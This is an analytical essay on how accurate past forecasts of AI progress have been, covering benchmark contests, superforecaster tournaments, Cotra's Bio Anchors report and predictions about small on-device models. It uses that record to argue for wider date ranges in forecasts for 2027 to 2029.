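AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* notes that predicted dates are spread over about a century. Many individual predictions must therefore be wrong, though the whole distribution could still be informative. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong and colleagues studied five famous cases, including the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched the field. They found that experts were generally overconfident and that explicit models did better than expert judgement.

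Armstrong and Sotala give two reasons to expect AI forecasts to be poor, and neither applies fully to small models. One reason is that people forecast well when they get quick feedback, but someone who predicts human-level AI in 20 years gets none for 20 years. Someone who predicts what a 16 GB laptop will run can check progress with every new release.

People are also better at predicting the results of steady work, which the paper calls "grind", than at predicting when someone will have a new insight. Moore's law is the standard example of grind. Halving a model's size a few more times looks like grind as long as known methods keep working. Byrnes's 12.5 GB mind depends on insight because it needs a method nobody has found.

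### A contest on mathematics and exam questions

Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at Berkeley whose group created the MATH benchmark, paid for a forecasting contest in August 2021. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best scores on four benchmarks by the end of June in each of the next four years, with a $5,000 prize pool for each benchmark. In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) compared the first year's forecasts with the results.

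| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Understanding video | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell in the far tails of the forecasts. The forecasters had expected MATH scores to pass 50% in 2025, which surprised Steinhardt because it seemed too optimistic, but scores passed 50% in 2022.

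Part of the problem was Hypermind's software, which limited how wide a range people could enter. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, thought a wider limit might have brought the MMLU result within his range. But he was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt also hired a separate group of forecasters, Samotsvety, who faced no such limit. They put a score of 50.3% at about the 75th percentile for 2026.

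The size of the MATH error also depended on a coincidence. The model that scored 50.3% came out on the day the question closed, and the record until then was about 7%. If the question had closed a day earlier, the same forecasters would have looked too optimistic. Any single date is therefore a noisy test of a forecast, including 31 December 2027.

Steinhardt entered his own forecasts for the second year. MATH reached 69.6% by June 2023, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. In *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), he ranks himself about level with the crowd on Metaculus, followed by the AI experts and then the generalist "superforecasters" from another tournament. He ranks Hypermind last because its MMLU forecast had again missed badly. He notes that two questions are a small sample.

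He had assumed from informal conversations that AI experts would do worse than generalists. The experts did better once they had to write down numbers with a little money at stake. This is a reason to discount offhand remarks, which make up much of what people have said about small models.

### Superforecasters and the Mathematical Olympiad

The other tournament, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, brought together 169 people, a mix of subject experts and superforecasters with strong records on general questions. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probability each group had given to the actual outcome of four AI questions. QuALITY tests understanding of long texts. The last row is about gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved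 in July 2025.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On the Olympiad question alone, a forecast of 2.3% has a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' forecast of 8.6% has a score of 0.84, because the event happened. The worst possible score is 1.

The ranges were also too narrow. In the tournament's opening round, the superforecasters put their 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 at 55%, according to Steinhardt. The best score had already passed 55% by June 2023. Many of them seem to have missed the 50.3% result, which had just appeared, and they raised their forecasts in the final round.

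Forecasters were too pessimistic about AI benchmark scores but too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove between 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the machines removed 0.01 million. These technologies need factories and customers, whereas a higher benchmark score requires only a model that does better on the test.

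The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the participants with two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The median of all their forecasts was much better than a typical individual's, but showed no sign of beating the trend rule. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules. Even so, the results support extending a trend, as Osman and Pateder do, over relying on intuition.

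### A coding test that moved too fast

The same institute now regularly surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, it asked them to predict the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert forecast 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the median expert's forecast for the end of 2030.

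The panel disagreed a great deal, and a quarter of the superforecasters had predicted at least 60% by 2030. The test also has only 15 problems, as a reader noted in a comment on the results, so GPT-5.2's score of 33% means it solved five. The forecast of 14% equals about two problems, so it was off by about three. Earlier models had together solved three of the 15, so GPT-5.2 added only two that no model had solved before. The forecast was still much too low, but the gap between 14% and 33% makes the jump in ability look larger than it was.

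The panel has responded to such surprises, with both experts and superforecasters expecting AI to have more impact than they had nine months earlier (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

### Forecasters who followed AI closely

People who watch AI closely have done much better on recent questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which 421 people, most early in their careers, made forecasts for the end of 2025. Half expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030, so they were unusually optimistic about the speed of progress.

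| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human baseline = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
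| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

On benchmarks, the median forecast was almost exactly right twice, too low twice and too high once, with no consistent bias like the one in 2022. Forecasts of real-world effects were worse. The survey used an outdated starting figure for revenue, but Epoch AI calculates that a correct one would have raised the forecast only to about $19 billion.

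The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its own models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score is

(0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) ÷ 3 = 0.26

which is slightly worse than saying 50% each time. Three questions can't prove much, but the group that forecast benchmarks so well had no measurable skill on these.

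The people who expected human-level machines before 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected them later. Accuracy about next year's benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of accuracy about the more distant future. In the tournament, accuracy on short-range questions also had little relation to beliefs about long-term risk.

### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research within three years. Lifland, one of its writers, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted it to be as plausible as such a detailed scenario could be. Its overall timeline was close to the median forecast of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when they began writing.

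A calibrated forecaster should expect events to happen later than their median forecast half the time. Adding details also makes a scenario less likely to come true in full. If a scenario has ten independent details, each with an 80% chance of happening, there is only an 11% chance that all ten will happen.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that progress on measurable quantities in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, progress the scenario expected in 12 months would take about 18. The people who wrote the scenario also graded it, though the result was unfavorable to their forecast.

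The 65% figure combines different kinds of error. The AI Futures Project now thinks the scenario overestimated how much AI tools were already speeding up researchers in early 2025, because a METR study of the question hadn't come out yet. Part of the shortfall therefore comes from misjudging the starting point rather than the speed of progress. In a comment on the newsletter Second Thoughts, one of the graders adds that the AI companies' revenue is ahead of what the scenario predicted.

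On Metaculus, the crowd's predicted date for "weakly general AI" has also moved later. The crowd came to expect slower progress than it had before, but the change doesn't show which forecast was more accurate, since the event may still come before the original date or long after the new one.

Other forecasts from the same period have been too cautious. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) presents predictions made in January for the whole year. By early March, its forecast for the length of software tasks that AI could complete already looked too low.

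### A forecast that depended on one number

The 2020 Biological Anchors report, by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, is the most useful precedent for the small-model forecasts because it has the same structure. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a human-level AI and how fast the computation available for training was growing. Together, these estimates put human-level AI in the 2050s.

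In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander traces the error in Cotra's forecast to her estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra counted "effective" computation, which grows when companies buy more chips and when better algorithms need less work for the same result. She was close on spending and chip prices, but she assumed that algorithms improved by 30% a year, and later estimates put the figure at 200%. Effective computation therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold.

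Small differences in a growth rate add up over a long distance. Alexander describes the distance to human-level AI in Cotra's model as about twelve powers of ten. At constant growth, the time to cover it is

years = 12 ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth)

which gives about 22 years at 3.6-fold and 12 years at 10.7-fold. Correcting only the figure for algorithms would raise growth from 3.6-fold to about 8.3-fold, which takes 13 years. One estimate thus accounts for most of the error. When the analyst John Crox put newer figures into a later version of the model, it gave a date of about 2030. (That is still a forecast, so the corrected model could turn out wrong too.)

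Cotra based her estimate mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a program from 2012, had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress than this because researchers find it easier to improve on a narrow, well-defined test. Later work found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where developers have already made most of the possible gains. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

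Her stated range gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely, so it didn't make up for the error. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety group Apollo Research, had warned that the model was overconfident because it used fixed values for the most important rates.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten offers a different explanation, that social pressure may have determined Cotra's answer in advance. If she had used a better figure for algorithms, she might have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable. Alexander replies that she had little freedom because only one suitable study existed when she wrote. The commenter responds that she did have choices, since she later shortened her forecast for several other reasons. Nobody can settle this from the numbers, but the same suspicion applies to anyone whose business gains from a particular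 date.

Osman's forecast also depends on a single rate from one study, the halving time in the Densing Law. Cotra's rate came from a narrow test and was too slow for the frontier. The Densing Law's rate could be too fast for abilities outside its benchmarks, as Li's result for rare facts suggests.

### Predictions about small and open models

Few people have made predictions about small models that are precise enough to check, and even fewer have made ones with deadlines that have passed. The table lists some of the clearest, including two about open-weight models in general, which have to improve before local models can.

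| Forecaster | Prediction | Outcome by October 2026 | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emad Mostaque, Stability AI, 2023 | ChatGPT will soon run on a phone without a connection | True of the 2023 version on benchmarks, less so on facts | Released downloadable models |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Open-source models will fade | Wrong | AI investor |
| Apple, June 2024 | A more personal Siri that acts across apps | Late | Sells phones |
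| Epoch AI, August 2025 | A gaming card matches the frontier after 6 to 12 months | About right in one rough check | None apparent |
| Dborin, 2026 | Open models catch up on 3 December 2026 | Not due, and he doubts it himself | Runs an AI company |

Whether Mostaque's claim was accurate depends on how it is read. In April 2024 Microsoft released Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. The company reported that it ran on an iPhone and came close to GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, on several benchmarks. Microsoft also acknowledged that a model this small couldn't store many facts. The claim was about right for reasoning tests but not for factual knowledge, and ChatGPT itself had improved by then.

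Apple put a model of about three billion parameters on its phones in 2024, but in March 2025 it said that the assistant features that were supposed to read the screen, draw on a user's messages and take actions in apps would take longer than it had thought. Some of these features depended on Apple's servers as well as the phone, so memory on the device wasn't the only obstacle.

Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* predicted human-level AI by 2027. According to *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), three of its eight major predictions are on track and four are undecided or too early to grade. His clearest mistake was predicting that open-source models, which local users depend on, would fade. This was too pessimistic, whereas the usual error is to be too optimistic.

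*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) shows why the choice of measure matters. Jamie Dborin, who founded the AI company Doubleword, started from a popular chart of how many months open-weight models trail closed ones on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line fitted to the trend reached zero on 3 December 2026, about six months after he wrote.

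He then repeated the calculation for 18 benchmarks. The average lag was just under five months and hardly changed over the period. On the coding index the lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while on most other tests it had grown moderately. Depending on the benchmark, a forecaster using the same method and models could therefore predict that open models would catch up by Christmas or that they never would. Pateder's forecast relies on the coding index.

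### Are benchmarks early and products late?

Epoch AI quotes a rule of thumb suggested by Dwarkesh Patel that models become more impressive as fast as optimists predict, but more useful only as fast as pessimists predict. The record gives this some support. Strong scores on MATH and MMLU and Olympiad gold all came much earlier than most forecasters expected, while Siri came late and public concern about AI barely grew.

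The 2021 contest offers a more direct hint. Progress was slower than expected on only one of its benchmarks, adversarial CIFAR-10, which tests dependability by measuring whether a model keeps working when someone tries to fool it. So the difference may have less to do with benchmarks versus products than with a model's best performance versus its consistency.

An assistant needs the second ability, because small error rates add up over many steps. That helps explain why small models can do well on GPQA Diamond and still score near zero on long tasks.

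Revenue is the strongest evidence against the rule. The 421 forecasters were more optimistic about AI than almost anyone, yet they underestimated revenue by nearly half. It is hard to explain why companies and individuals spent so much more than expected if the systems weren't useful. But people will pay for a tool that they have to check, so revenue doesn't show that the tool is dependable. The revenue also comes mostly from large models in data centres, so it is weak evidence of whether anyone will rely on a small one at home.

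The median forecast for RE-Bench was nearly perfect, but Epoch AI raises a related problem with the benchmark. The benchmark's tasks are tidy and give the model quick feedback, while real AI research involves huge programs and many jobs at once. A forecaster can therefore predict the score exactly without knowing what the model will be able to do in real research.

### Remembered predictions are a biased sample

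People remember predictions that were spectacularly right or wrong and forget the many in between. A post predicting that a frontier model will run on a gaming PC will circulate again if it comes true, but if it fails, few people besides critics who collect failed predictions will think of it again. Neither the recirculated posts nor the critics' collections show how often such predictions are right.

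Old forecasts of human-level AI are also easy to misjudge by looking only at the boldest ones. In the 1970s the computer scientist Donald Michie surveyed researchers in the field, and most of them apparently didn't expect human-level AI by 2014. The famous public statements of that era were much bolder, and on their own they would make the whole field look wildly overconfident.

Contests with fixed questions avoid much of this, because the organisers score every answer. But the organisers still choose the questions, and researchers like to ask about benchmarks on which models are doing badly. Low scores have more room to rise than to fall, so these benchmarks can easily produce surprises. At least one person told Steinhardt's group that the MATH benchmark was pointless because models would never cope with it.

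MATH and MMLU appear in both Steinhardt's contest and the tournament, and the same unexpected result in June 2022 contradicted both groups' forecasts. Counting these as two separate failures would exaggerate the evidence that forecasters underestimate AI. Only 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have answers so far, mostly because the others concern later years.

The small-model table is an even weaker sample. It contains five predictions by well-known people and companies, which were chosen because they could be checked. The table can show how such predictions go wrong, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do.

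### What this means for forecasts of 2027 to 2029

The record supports widening the ranges of the benchmark score forecasts, but gives little reason to move them earlier or later. Informed forecasters had no clear bias in 2025, but their individual errors were large. If scores rose steadily through the year, Cybench passed its forecast score after about seven months instead of 12. SWE-bench Verified started at 71.7% and rose only a little more than half as far as expected, so at that rate it would have needed about 21 months to reach its forecast score.

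A simple way to widen a forecast date into a range is to take half the expected wait as the early end and one and a half times the wait as the late end. The multiplier of one and a half is the ratio implied by *AI 2027*'s grade. The table applies this method to the three dated forecasts, measuring the wait from mid-2026 for Osman, from August for Jin and from October for Pateder.

| Forecaster | Stated date | Half the wait | One and a half times the wait |
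|---|---|---|---|
| Osman | Late 2027 | Spring 2027 | Autumn 2028 |
| Jin | End of 2027 | Spring 2027 | Summer 2028 |
| Pateder | Early 2029 | Late 2027 | Early 2030 |

These ranges are too narrow to count as 90% ranges. AI systems reached 50% on MATH in about a fifth of the time the contest forecast, and progress on SWE-bench Verified would have been slower than its range allowed. Steinhardt says most novices underestimate how wide a 95% range has to be, and he credits his own better results to practice.

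Cotra's mistake suggests that forecasters should also test how their date changes across a range of values for the number that matters most. For Osman, that number is the halving time. If it is 7 months instead of 3.5, the reduction he needs takes 30 months instead of 15, which is longer than the widened wait in the table. That change alone could push his date into 2029.

The forecasts need later dates as well as wider ranges if "capable" means an assistant that someone can leave to work alone. Pateder adds 6 to 12 months for real work. Apple's features slipped by at least that much, even though Apple controlled the phone, the operating system and the model. The record includes too few finished products to estimate a typical delay, but a long delay is more likely because small models are weak at long tasks.
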